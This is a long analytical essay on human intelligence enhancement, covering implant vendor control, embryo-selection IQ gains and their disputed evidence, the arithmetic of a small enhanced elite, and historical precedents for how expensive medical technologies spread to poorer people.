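An implant's electrodes only detect or deliver electricity. Software interprets the signals and determines what to send back, and the company that maintains the software can change it after the operation. Within weeks of Arbaugh's surgery, some of the implant's threads had slipped out of place and he lost some control of the cursor, until Neuralink's engineers restored it by rewriting the software. A company with this kind of remote access can also take an ability away.

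A company can leave people with unsupported implants without having bad intentions. Second Sight, an American firm, sold retinal implants that gave some sight to more than 350 blind people, then stopped supporting the devices when it ran into financial trouble. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes how patients were left with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade.

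An enhanced mind would be more exposed than these patients. Imagine a lawyer whose implant supplies half her working memory. The manufacturer could triple the subscription price, and she would have to pay or lose her career. A government could order the company to slow down political opponents' implants or hand over recordings of their brain activity. If the device also wrote to her brain, an update could make some arguments feel slightly more convincing, and she might mistake the resulting opinion for her own. A chatbot user who suspects manipulation can switch to a different chatbot, but the lawyer might need brain surgery to change suppliers. She would also be using the suspect device to decide whether to have the surgery.

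Law and design could reduce this control. Legislators could require companies to support implants for life and to let owners install other software, and no operator could withdraw an open-weight model running on the owner's hardware. A headset that needs no surgery would be easier to stop using than an implant, though its maker could still collect brain data. Today's implants give a company control over a cursor or a synthetic voice, but very little over anyone's thoughts.

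That would change as the machine did more of the thinking, and the best machines would probably run in the data centres of a few AI companies. Altman runs one of those companies and co-founded Merge Labs, and Musk controls both Neuralink and an AI developer. If a billion people merged with AI run by these companies, they might all become more capable, but a handful of executives would be able to alter how they thought.

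## How large an advantage enhancement could give

Nobody has yet made a healthy person more intelligent with an implant. Embryo selection is the only method on sale whose effect researchers can estimate, and couples who use it can probably expect their child to gain 2 to 7 IQ points. Some proposed methods might add 50 points, but they depend on biology that nobody has worked out.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

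Suppose a couple has n embryos and implants the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. Compared with picking an embryo at random, their average gain in IQ points is

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R² / 2)

E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score accounts for. The formula divides R² by 2 because the embryos are siblings. Each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA, so only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents, and a couple can't select for the rest.

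For a score that accounts for 12% of the variation, like the one Benson-Tilsen cites, the best of ten embryos gives 1.54 × 15 × √(0.12 / 2), or about 5.7 points. Other scores and numbers of embryos give these gains:

| Embryos | Score from 2019 (4.3%) | Benson-Tilsen's example (12%) | Nucleus in 2026 (19%) | Possible future score (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
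| 10 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 19.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. A couple with a thousand embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple with ten. Better scores help more, but the gain grows with the square root of R², the share of variation a score accounts for, so doubling the gain requires quadrupling R².

Most couples would gain less than the row for ten embryos shows. A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*). Older women have fewer usable embryos because a larger share of their embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, about 35% when the woman is 35 and about 60% when she is 40.

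The best embryo may also fail to become a baby. If each transfer has an even chance of success, a couple with ten embryos will have to use the second-best or a worse one half the time, and their average gain will drop from 5.7 points to about 4.1. The writer Gwern Branwen modelled such losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos should have added about 3 points. Once Branwen allowed for how many eggs the patients produced and how many embryos they lost to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the expected gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

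Scores also usually predict less well within families than in the general population. If parents with a certain variant tend to give their children more books, the variant will correlate with higher IQ even if it does nothing to the child's brain. A score built from such data will partly predict which home a child grows up in, but embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies made this mistake with well-off families and ethnic groups, and that companies can test for it by checking whether the sibling with the higher score does better. If effects within families are half as large as in the population, the gain of 5.7 points becomes 2.8.

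Parents who select for health as well as intelligence get a smaller gain in each. Karavani and colleagues show that selecting for several unrelated traits with equal weight divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits. A couple who gave intelligence and three unrelated traits equal weight would get half the IQ gain they would get by selecting for intelligence alone.

### Published estimates

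Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, gave a more optimistic estimate of about 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They assumed a score that captured all the genetic variation among siblings, and no such score exists. Even so, they expected selection on its own to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over the next 50 years. They thought it could enable very large changes if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

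Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults and ranked them using a genetic score for IQ available in 2019. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo raised predicted IQ by an average of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. These figures are out of date because the score accounted for only 4.3% of the variation in IQ, less than newer scores do. They predicted that genetic studies of about ten million people would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points.

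Two companies now claim to have reached that level without such large studies. Herasight tested its genetic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Siblings who scored one standard deviation higher than their brother or sister did better on a short reasoning test by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. After correcting for the test's inaccuracy and adding a smaller group of American children, the company put the figure at about 0.45. This corresponds to a gain of about 7.3 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos.

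Nucleus advertises a larger number. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's September 2026 model predicts a 14.3-point gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and a 10.8-point gap with five. Without the test, a couple could expect an average embryo, so the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is half the gap, or about 7.2 points with ten embryos and 5.4 with five. The formula gives almost exactly the same gains for a score that accounts for 19% of the variation, the figure Nucleus reports.

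The companies' estimates are therefore consistent with each other. They also fit a rougher range in *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of much stronger methods. It puts the gain from an early service by the company Heliospect at 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on the number of embryos.

### What geneticists dispute

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, calculates that selecting among ten embryos would gain at most about 6 IQ points, even with the best possible polygenic score from current kinds of genetic study. Herasight and Nucleus both claim gains above this calculated maximum.

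Much of this disagreement may be about measurement error. The reasoning test in UK Biobank has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people's scores on two attempts correlate at only about 0.61. A noisy test makes any predictor look worse than it is. Herasight corrects for this by dividing its result of 0.36 by the square root of 0.61, which gives 0.46. Without the correction, the gain from ten embryos would be about 5.8 points, just under the critics' limit.

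The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents want a more intelligent child, and an embryo's genes can't affect the child's luck on test day. But it assumes that the short test measures the same ability as a full IQ test, only less accurately. The American data are somewhat reassuring, because those children took ten tests, which gave a much more reliable measure, and the corrected figure was still 0.41.

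Herasight sells the score it tested and keeps the exact method secret, so outsiders can't fully check these results. But it repeated its main analyses with a weaker score built from public data and reached similar conclusions. Neither company has followed children whose parents chose them this way. The first baby from this kind of selection was born in 2020, so nobody will be able to compare such children's adult IQs with the predictions for years.

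In September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict IQ, height, eye colour and disease. Radar Digital reports that the NAD saw no adequate evidence that Nucleus could identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

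Nucleus could be right about the average gain and still be unable to do that. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families, averaging nearly ten adult children each, to see what would have happened if the parents had selected for height using a polygenic score. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and was shorter than the average sibling in 5. The score accounted for about 24% of the variation in height, more than the 19% that Nucleus reports for intelligence. In another of their examples, a couple of average intelligence uses a fairly good polygenic score for IQ to select the best of ten embryos, and the child still has about a one-in-four chance of a below-average IQ.

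Researchers also disagree about side effects. Karavani and colleagues warn that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia, so selecting for IQ could increase the risk of both, although high IQ is associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Herasight looked for harmful side effects and found none that were substantial. Its score also works less well in some ancestry groups, with an effect about two-thirds as large among African Americans. This would reduce a gain of 7.3 points to less than 5, so an enhanced class that depended on these scores would start with a bias towards people of European ancestry.

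Geneticists are divided over embryo selection. Porneso writes that many academic geneticists regarded it as science fiction until they learned that some of their colleagues were behind the companies offering it. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics still treats polygenic scores as a research tool and recommends against using them in clinics.

### Benson-Tilsen's 50 points

If the gain from embryo selection is 7 points at best, a gain of 50 needs a different method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen derives the figure of 50 as follows:

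1. A score that accounts for at least 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it, which he rounds down to a third.
2. Raising a genome's score by one standard deviation should therefore raise IQ by a third of a standard deviation, or 5 points.
3. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by about 50 points.

Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 standard deviations. A family could reach ten standard deviations if it selected this way for nine generations and every child married someone with an equally high score, but this would take more than two centuries.

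Iterated embryo selection would carry out several generations of selection in a laboratory. Scientists would make embryos, select the best, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Only the final embryos would become children. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article, Shulman first described the current form of the idea in 2009. Branwen thinks a dozen or so rounds might raise a trait by many standard deviations. The children would need ancestors from several families to supply enough genetic variation, so they might not look much like the couple who raised them.

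Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes other methods that he thinks could plausibly work within two decades. One is to select chromosomes instead of embryos. An embryo with an excellent copy of one chromosome often has a poor copy of another, and the two partly cancel out. If a laboratory could take the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome, a 12% score would add roughly 20 points in one generation. This assumes that the 23 chromosomes matter equally and that parents pass them on whole. Branwen estimates a larger gain of about two standard deviations, or 30 points, but notes that scientists can't yet read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying it.

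Multiplex editing would change many places in the genome at once. A laboratory could edit some stem cells, grow them, check their DNA for mistakes, and edit the best ones again. If each successful edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 successful edits. Branwen thinks making more than a few different edits is impractical with current tools.

Editing has a difficulty that selection avoids. A polygenic score identifies variants that correlate with higher intelligence, but often the variant that affects the brain is a different one nearby on the same stretch of DNA. Selecting an embryo or a chromosome captures both variants, but editing only the one in the score may have no effect on intelligence. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in parts of the genome with no known function, so it's hard to tell which ones are causes.

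All of these methods also face Benson-Tilsen's main bottleneck, the epigenomic state, because a cell that has spent months in a dish is likely to have the wrong chemical marks on its DNA. Researchers have made steady progress turning ordinary cells into eggs, mostly in mice and rats. But Branwen doubts that anyone can forecast when repeated selection will work in humans, and points out that people once expected human cloning to arrive long before now.

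### Whether the estimate would hold

A genome ten standard deviations above the average for intelligence is far outside anything researchers have observed, and chance has almost certainly never produced one in human history. The estimate assumes that each extra favourable variant keeps adding the same amount to intelligence, which is a good approximation among ordinary people but is untested so far above the average.

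Some corrections would lower the 50-point estimate and others would raise it. Herasight found that its score's effect was about 12% smaller within families than in the population, and a similar reduction would lower the estimate to 44 points. If the effect were only half as large within families, the gain would be 25 points. But Herasight's score is stronger than the one Benson-Tilsen used. If its corrected figure of 0.45 is right, ten standard deviations would add 67 points, and a 50-point gain would take only seven or eight.

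Benson-Tilsen also discusses "Algernon's law", the argument that if a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. He answers that laboratories could select much more strongly than evolution did. Like Bostrom and Ord, he also argues that a brain's energy needs matter less now that food is plentiful. He may be right about energy, but such strong selection may harm health. Farmers have selected dairy cattle and broiler chickens very strongly for production, and Karavani and colleagues note that both developed serious health problems as a result.

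A genome can produce a very high IQ, since people with IQs above 150 exist. Branwen calculates that a clone of the most exceptional donor alive would score three or four standard deviations above average, after allowing for the donor's luck. Cloning wouldn't require a polygenic score, but it's illegal in many places, and few parents would want a child unrelated to at least one of them.

Gene editing in adults would probably raise intelligence less than the same edits in an embryo. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

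So a gain of 50 IQ points is a reasonable target for research but a poor forecast. The actual gain might be 25 or 70 points, or the method might produce unhealthy children and never reach a clinic.

### What a small enhanced class would look like

The difference between 7 points and 50 is much greater than it sounds, because so few people have very high IQs. Imagine a million births, of which 1%, or 10,000, are enhanced. If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 1,336 of the 990,000 unenhanced children will score above 145, and about 31 will score above 160. The enhanced children's share of each group depends on how much they gained:

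| IQ gain | Enhanced children above 145 | Enhanced share of everyone above 145 | Enhanced share of everyone above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 56 | 4% | 6% |
| 15 points | 228 | 15% | 30% |
| 30 points | 1,587 | 54% | 88% |
| 50 points | 6,306 | 83% | 99% |

With a gain of 7 points, an enhanced child is about four times as likely as an unenhanced one to score above 145. But 24 out of every 25 people who score that high are unenhanced, so enhancement would barely change the makeup of a university department or a cabinet that recruited only from this group.

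A gain of 50 IQ points would make a child more than 450 times as likely to reach 145. If one in every hundred children born were enhanced this much, they would make up five out of six people at that level and nearly everyone above 160. If the true gain were 25 points, they would still make up about 41% of those above 145.

These figures assume that the enhanced children would otherwise have been average. But the first parents to pay would probably be well educated. If their children would have averaged 110 anyway, those children would make up about 7% of people above 145 without enhancement and about 19% with a 7-point gain. Observers might attribute the whole 19% to the technology, although part of the advantage came from the parents.

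Embryo selection as companies now sell it therefore gives little reason to fear a genetic ruling class. It could add to the advantages that rich children already have, but it wouldn't separate them from everyone else. But if strong enhancement worked and stayed restricted to 1% of births, that 1% could fill most of the positions that depend on extreme intellectual ability. They wouldn't necessarily hold power too, since voters and shareholders don't choose leaders by IQ.

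Even then, ten thousand enhanced births could never produce more than ten thousand highly intelligent people, however good the method became. To get more, clinics would have to enhance more births, which would also make the enhanced class less exclusive. Scores would also vary within the class. After a gain of 50 points, 37% of its members would still score below 145, and no member could benefit from later improvements to the method.

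AI has neither limit, since its owner can run more copies of a model and later replace them all with a better one. An organisation with enough money could double the number of its AI researchers and make each one more capable in the same month. The size and ability of an enhanced generation would depend on choices parents had made decades earlier.

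## Who gets expensive medical technologies, and how soon others follow

Strong enhancement would create a ruling class only if most families had to go without it for a long time. Earlier medical technologies give some idea of how long they might wait. Rich and educated people nearly always get a new treatment first. Everyone else has sometimes caught up within a few years, but in other cases is still waiting decades later.

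### Why gaps widen before they narrow

Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000), in *Explaining trends in inequities*, proposed the "inverse equity hypothesis" to explain why health gaps between rich and poor grow at some times and shrink at others:

1. A new treatment reaches better-off people first, so the gap grows.
2. The rich eventually become about as healthy as the treatment can make them, and stop gaining.
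3. The poor get the treatment later and keep gaining, so the gap shrinks.

They checked this against three sets of data on child health in Brazil. Both rich and poor children became healthier, but inequality in illness and death sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, as the hypothesis predicts.

A much larger study, *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2018), used 286 national surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to compare how often women in each fifth of the wealth distribution gave birth in a hospital or clinic. The gap was widest when about half of all births took place in one. When few births did, the richest fifth was far ahead of everyone else. Once the national share passed 60%, the main problem was that the poorest fifth lagged behind everyone else.

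At first, most people miss out on an expensive medical technology, and this majority can vote for public funding. Later, only a poor minority misses out, and politicians can more easily ignore them.

The second step may not apply to enhancement, because intelligence has no known limit comparable to being fully vaccinated. If better enhancements kept arriving, as Sparrow expects, the rich might never stop gaining.

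The economists Sherry Glied and Adriana Lleras-Muney have a simple model of what happens when a technology keeps improving. In Glied and Lleras-Muney (2003), in *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation*, the medical technology available to a person at time t is

A(t) = T₀ × e^(λ(t − w))

where T₀ is the starting level, λ is the rate of progress and w is how many years the person takes to adopt something new. Educated people have a smaller w. If one person is d years behind another, the leader's technology is better by a factor of e^(λd). With progress of 2% a year and a ten-year delay, the leader is 22% ahead. With progress of 10% a year and the same delay, the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. If progress stopped, the follower would catch up completely.

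Glied and Lleras-Muney (2008), in *Technological innovation and inequality in health*, tested the idea on American deaths from different diseases in 1980 and 1990, and on cancer records from 1973 to 1993. Educated people might live longer for unrelated reasons, such as healthy children staying at school longer, so the study used compulsory schooling laws, which kept some children at school regardless of their health. Glied and Lleras-Muney measured progress against each disease by the number of active drug ingredients available and by how fast its death rate changed. Education gave people a larger survival advantage against diseases where there had been more progress. In a later version of the 2003 paper, they found that the advantage was larger for recent progress than for older, which suggests that less educated people catch up given time.

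Statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that went on sale in the late 1980s, show how a drug can even reverse a gap between rich and poor. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale compared national health surveys from 1976–80, 1988–94 and 1999–2004. Richer Americans had higher cholesterol than poorer ones in the first survey, probably because they could afford more meat and butter, but lower cholesterol by the last. Fox News' *Statins creating a social gap in cholesterol levels* reports that the richest group was 70% more likely than the poorest to take statins, and that average cholesterol fell twice as far among wealthier people.

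High cholesterol also became less common among poorer people, falling from 28% to 17% of women and from 25% to 17% of men. Chang said that the surveys couldn't prove statins caused the reversal. Chang expected cheaper generic versions to help the poor most, since taking a pill is easier than finding the money for fresh food or the time for exercise. But Medical Xpress's *Use of statins favors the wealthy, creating new social disparities in cholesterol* (2009) noted that statins had not yet spread widely across all income levels.

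The patents on the main statins have since expired, and many versions now cost a few dollars a month. *Association Between Poverty and Appropriate Statin Prescription for the Treatment of Hyperlipidemia* found almost no relationship between patients' income and whether they got the right prescription, with a correlation of 0.035 before November 2013 and 0.026 afterwards. The patients came from a heart-disease registry, so the study left out people who never see a specialist. But according to NEJM, survey data from 2015 to 2020 showed that Black men and non-Mexican Hispanic women who were eligible for statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke were about 30% less likely to take them than white men.

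A low price removes only one obstacle to using a new technology. Weiss, Rydland and colleagues (2018), in *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, reviewed 33 studies and found that the effect on inequality depended on the technology and the setting. They concluded that researchers should look at how well people can use a new technology as well as whether they can get it.

### Four treatments that spread at very different speeds

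HIV drugs spread first within rich countries. By 1996, the first year of modern combination therapy, 49% of infected Americans with a college degree had used it, compared with 22% of those who hadn't finished high school. By 1998 the figures were 79% and 65%, narrowing the gap from 27 percentage points to 14. According to Glied and Lleras-Muney, in 1987–88 access to AZT, an earlier drug, differed by race and by how patients had caught the virus, but those differences had largely disappeared by 1989–90.

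Most people with HIV lived in poorer countries and waited much longer for treatment. Around 2000, a year of combination therapy cost more than $10,000. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla could offer a version for about $350 because Indian law did not then recognise patents on medicines themselves. Activists shamed drug companies into dropping a lawsuit against South Africa over cheaper medicines, and rich governments began paying for treatment abroad. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys drugs for poorer countries, was paying less than $45 for a year's supply.

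By 2024, about 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were getting treatment. Treatment had taken 28 years to reach three-quarters of people with the virus, and millions had died in the meantime. The pills had always been fairly cheap to make, but one leading brand still has an American list price of more than $40,000 a year. People who have access can also lose it. The American government's freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 disrupted treatment programmes in many countries.

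GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite, have become cheaper sooner. Wegovy, a brand of the GLP-1 drug semaglutide, won American approval for weight loss in 2021 and had a list price of about $1,350 a month. A 2024 estimate put the cost of making a month's supply of semaglutide at under $5. By late 2025, Americans who paid for Wegovy themselves could get it for $349 a month, and in January 2026 a pill version went on sale at $149 a month for the starting dose. Competition from Eli Lilly's drug and pressure from the White House helped bring prices down.

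The main semaglutide patents expired in India and China in March 2026, which opened both markets to generic makers. The American patents last until about 2032. Even so, about one in eight American adults said in a late 2025 poll by the health research group KFF that they were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss, diabetes or another condition.

Gene therapies are a discouraging precedent. Glybera, which treated a rare disorder of fat metabolism, won European approval in 2012 and later went on sale at about $1 million per patient. It had one paying patient, and its maker let the approval lapse in 2017. Prices have since risen. Casgevy costs $2.2 million in the United States, and Lenmeldy, for a fatal childhood brain disease, costs $4.25 million.

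Much of the difficulty of providing Casgevy, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, comes from how doctors give it. They collect stem cells from the patient's blood, a laboratory edits them, and the patient has chemotherapy before getting them back. Each batch is for one person, so the manufacturer can't mass-produce it like a pill. Public insurance can make the price almost irrelevant to a patient, and more than 30 American states have joined a federal scheme that ties what they pay for sickle cell gene therapies to the results. But most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could give the treatment even if it were free.

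IVF is the closest precedent for embryo selection, and it hasn't become cheap. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and a cycle in the United States still starts at about $15,000, according to D'Agostino. Public funding greatly increases the number of people who use it. Israel pays for IVF until a woman has two children or turns 45, and about 5% of Israeli babies are conceived through IVF, roughly twice the American share.

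American surveys have found that white women are about twice as likely as Black or Hispanic women to have had medical help to conceive, although infertility is at least as common among Black women. Requiring insurers to pay for treatment doesn't fully close this gap. Massachusetts has required many insurers to cover IVF since 1987, yet when Jain and Hornstein surveyed patients there for a 2005 study, most were white, highly educated and well paid.

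| Technology | Introduced | Price | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | 1978 | Still about $15,000 or more per cycle in the US | 2.6% of US births in 2023; about 5% in Israel |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | From over $10,000 a year to under $45 in poorer countries | 77% of people with HIV in 2024 |
| Gene therapies such as Casgevy | 2012 (European approval of Glybera) | About $1 million at first; now often $2 million to $4 million | A very small share of those who could benefit |
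| Wegovy and similar drugs | 2021 for Wegovy | From about $1,350 a month to $349 or less in the US | About 12% of US adults in late 2025, including people with diabetes |

HIV and weight-loss drugs were cheap enough to make for wide access to be possible, but patents let sellers charge far more than the manufacturing cost. Prices fell when generic makers, a rival drug or a government forced them down. *The Emergence of Personalized Health Technology* describes the usual commercial version of this process, in which companies charge a lot at first to recover their research costs, and then competition and larger production runs lower prices.

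Public payment matters most when a service is expensive to provide, because competition can't push its price below the cost of staff and equipment. In *Social inequalities in access to cancer screening and early detection*, Santos, Monteiro and colleagues found that educated people in São Paulo were more likely to have cancer screening, but that the gap shrank between 2003 and 2015 as the public health system provided more of the tests. Each mammogram needs a machine and trained staff, as IVF does, so this example is more relevant to enhancement than the price of a pill.

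### What embryo screening costs and who buys it

In November 2026, Nucleus charged about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos, according to Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026). Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that screening costs up to $50,000 and that Orchid calculates only health risks. Nucleus also sells a package of screening and IVF for about $40,000.

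The cost depends on whether a couple needs IVF anyway. If they do, Nucleus's test adds $6,000. A couple who could conceive without help would pay at least $21,000 for one cycle and the test. By the company's figures, five embryos would give either couple an average gain of about 5.4 IQ points, so the couple who needs IVF would pay roughly $1,100 per point and the other couple $3,900. Independent estimates of the gain are mostly lower, which would make each point more expensive.

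Few people have bought screening so far. In May 2026 the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States every year.

The customers NPR interviewed were well off but not tycoons, and they mostly wanted to avoid disease. Christian Ward, a tax accountant in Las Vegas whose wife is a nurse practitioner, has type 1 diabetes and doesn't want to pass it on. Max Reilly, from British Columbia, worries mainly about Alzheimer's disease, though he and his wife would also like the smartest children possible. *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026), written by another customer under a pen name, explains how to weigh different diseases when ranking embryos. Nothing about these buyers suggests that they plan to make their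 families powerful for generations, though people who agree to talk to reporters or write essays may not be typical.

Demand for healthy children could spread selection for intelligence to people who would never have paid for it separately. A couple who bought an embryo test to reduce their child's risk of diabetes could also get an IQ prediction, and would have little reason to ignore it if two embryos looked equally healthy.

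### Whether editing would become cheap

GeneSmith, the pseudonymous author of *How to Make Superbabies*, expects embryo editing to increase inequality at first and considers this the biggest worry about the technology, apart from AI making it irrelevant. But GeneSmith thinks almost everyone could eventually have it. The argument goes like this:

1. Editing an embryo takes a few microlitres of chemicals at most, and probably a few nanolitres, so the materials are cheap.
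2. Collecting genetic data from huge numbers of people is expensive, but researchers only have to do it once.
3. Costs fall when companies do something on a large scale.
4. So nothing about the technology itself would keep it expensive for long.

The second step is right about research costs. If developing a method and proving it safe cost $1 billion, that would be $100,000 per child when spread over the first 10,000 children, and $1,000 per child when spread over a million.

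The first step is much weaker, because materials are a small part of the bill. Editing an embryo currently requires IVF. A woman injects hormones for a week or two, has repeated scans and blood tests, and then has a minor operation to remove her eggs. Embryologists fertilise the eggs and grow the embryos for several days. Nearly all of this is skilled work, which doesn't become cheaper just because more people want it. Even if editing and testing were free, having the child would still cost about $15,000, and more if the first cycle failed.

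Editing itself would also take skilled work, perhaps months of it for the large changes that strong enhancement requires. The technology is improving. In June 2026, according to D'Agostino, researchers at Columbia University reported editing early human embryos far more accurately and with much less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments. But Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the method isn't ready for reproductive use.

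A reader of GeneSmith's essay also objected that regulation might keep prices high. Regulators could demand expensive trials, forcing companies to charge more, and strict rules might protect the first company from competitors. Gene therapy offers some support for this. Regulators will rightly insist on careful trials for edited children.

The physical burden of IVF would also put people off. *Inequalities in reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health in Vietnam* found that between 1997 and 2006, immunisation was among the most equally shared kinds of care, while care that required several visits, such as four or more antenatal appointments, was among the least. *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, which draws on surveys from up to 113 countries, found that birth in a hospital or clinic was the most unequally shared service. IVF requires many visits, time off work and a clinic within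 reach, so a cleaner in a rural area might be unable to use it even if the government paid for all of it.

GeneSmith's prediction becomes much more plausible if scientists learn to make eggs from skin or blood cells. Collecting eggs would no longer require hormones and an operation, and machines might eventually do much of the laboratory work. Strong enhancement may depend on the same advance, so the most powerful methods might also become cheap, though nobody has yet made a healthy baby from such eggs.

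### Why a late start can't be made up

Embryo methods can't enhance people who have already been born, whereas some drugs still help people who get them late. Someone who got HIV drugs in 2005 instead of 1997 spent eight years in needless danger, but the drugs still worked if they were alive to take them. Someone with high cholesterol can start taking statins at 50. If ordinary families got strong enhancement 15 years after the rich did, about 54 million Americans would be born in between, and nearly all of them would remain unenhanced for life.

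In autumn 2025, Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) imagines the dread of parents who read the advertisements and realised that their toddlers had already missed the chance.

The problem is less serious for disease. Metacelsus points out that a boy born in 2027 with a high genetic risk of heart disease probably won't fall ill until middle age, when treatments will be much better and many of today's expensive drugs will be cheap generics, so his parents can worry less about that risk when they choose an embryo. An unselected child can catch up by taking a pill at 45, but someone who missed out on 30 IQ points will have no similar remedy at that age unless someone invents a way to enhance adults.

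Equal access at birth would also take a long time to produce equality among adults. If every American baby were enhanced from 2050 onwards, the oldest would be 20 in 2070, and only about a fifth of the population would have benefited. Rich and poor babies would have the same access, but every enhanced person old enough to run a company or a ministry would still come from a family that had paid for enhancement.

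A second difference from most medicine is that part of the benefit is competitive. One person taking statins doesn't make anyone else's heart worse, but if half the applicants to a medical school are enhanced, the others are less likely to get in, even though their own abilities haven't changed. This makes delayed access more harmful and gives parents a reason to buy something they would otherwise have avoided. A couple who dislike the idea might still go through IVF because their child would have to compete with enhanced children.

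Intelligence also has benefits that don't depend on how intelligent other people are, such as understanding a doctor's advice. As Buchanan argues, unenhanced people would also gain from enhanced people's discoveries. So a child born too early to be enhanced wouldn't necessarily live worse than people do today. The child's lasting disadvantage would be in competition for jobs and positions, which greatly affects who holds power.

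The campaign for wider access to embryo enhancement might also be weaker than the one for HIV drugs. Many of the activists who forced down the price of HIV drugs had the virus themselves and would have died without treatment. People who missed out on embryo enhancement would gain nothing personally from extending it to others, and might face more competition from the young if it spread. Couples about to have children would have the most to gain, but most are in that position for only a few years. They might still win, since parents and grandparents vote in large numbers.

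### Public funding, bans and travel

A rich country could afford to offer embryo selection to everyone. If all 3.6 million American births a year involved one IVF cycle and a $6,000 test, the total cost would be about $76 billion, roughly 1.5% of the country's health spending. Many couples would need two or three cycles, which might at least double the cost. But most people would decline, at least at first, and a large public buyer could negotiate lower prices.

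A government would struggle to justify that spending for 5 IQ points, especially while doctors' organisations say that polygenic screening isn't ready for patients. If a method safely added 30 points, the government might recover the money through higher tax receipts. Governments would therefore have the strongest reason to pay for the methods most likely to create an elite. The danger is the delay between the first private sales and public funding, because each year of delay would add another group of children whose parents had to pay. A government could shorten the delay by funding trials and agreeing in advance to cover any method that passed them.

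Public funding would give governments some control over enhancement. A health ministry that paid for nearly all of it could decide which traits parents could select for, and an authoritarian one might favour obedience if anyone found a way to predict it. Governments could limit this danger by paying for treatment at any licensed clinic and letting parents choose the embryo, though the ministry would still decide which methods to approve.

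Funding also wouldn't persuade people who distrust the technology, and Massachusetts's experience suggests that educated couples would use a free service more than other couples would. Funding would still do far more for equality than leaving enhancement to the market.

A ban would reduce the number of enhanced children, but the parents who evaded it would mostly be rich. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. He had completed the procedure in Mexico because American rules prevented it. Couples already travel for surrogacy and donor eggs. Border guards cannot tell whether a pregnant woman chose her embryo by its genes, and few countries would punish a child for how the parents conceived it.

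Some parents might not have to travel. By law, British clinics may test embryos only for certain serious conditions and may not choose among them by predicted IQ. But the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some couples were using data-protection law to get their embryos' genetic data from British clinics and sending it to Herasight in the United States for scoring. They could then tell the clinic which embryo they preferred. Families with tens of thousands of dollars to spend could therefore get the service even though British companies could not openly sell it.

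Such evasion matters more if enhancement works well. With today's embryo selection, a few hundred families who broke the rules would gain a few IQ points each, with no noticeable effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that a method added 50 points, and a ban cut its use from 5% of births to 0.5%, making the enhanced group more exclusive. Under the same assumptions as the earlier table, that 0.5% would still make up about 70% of everyone with an IQ above 145.

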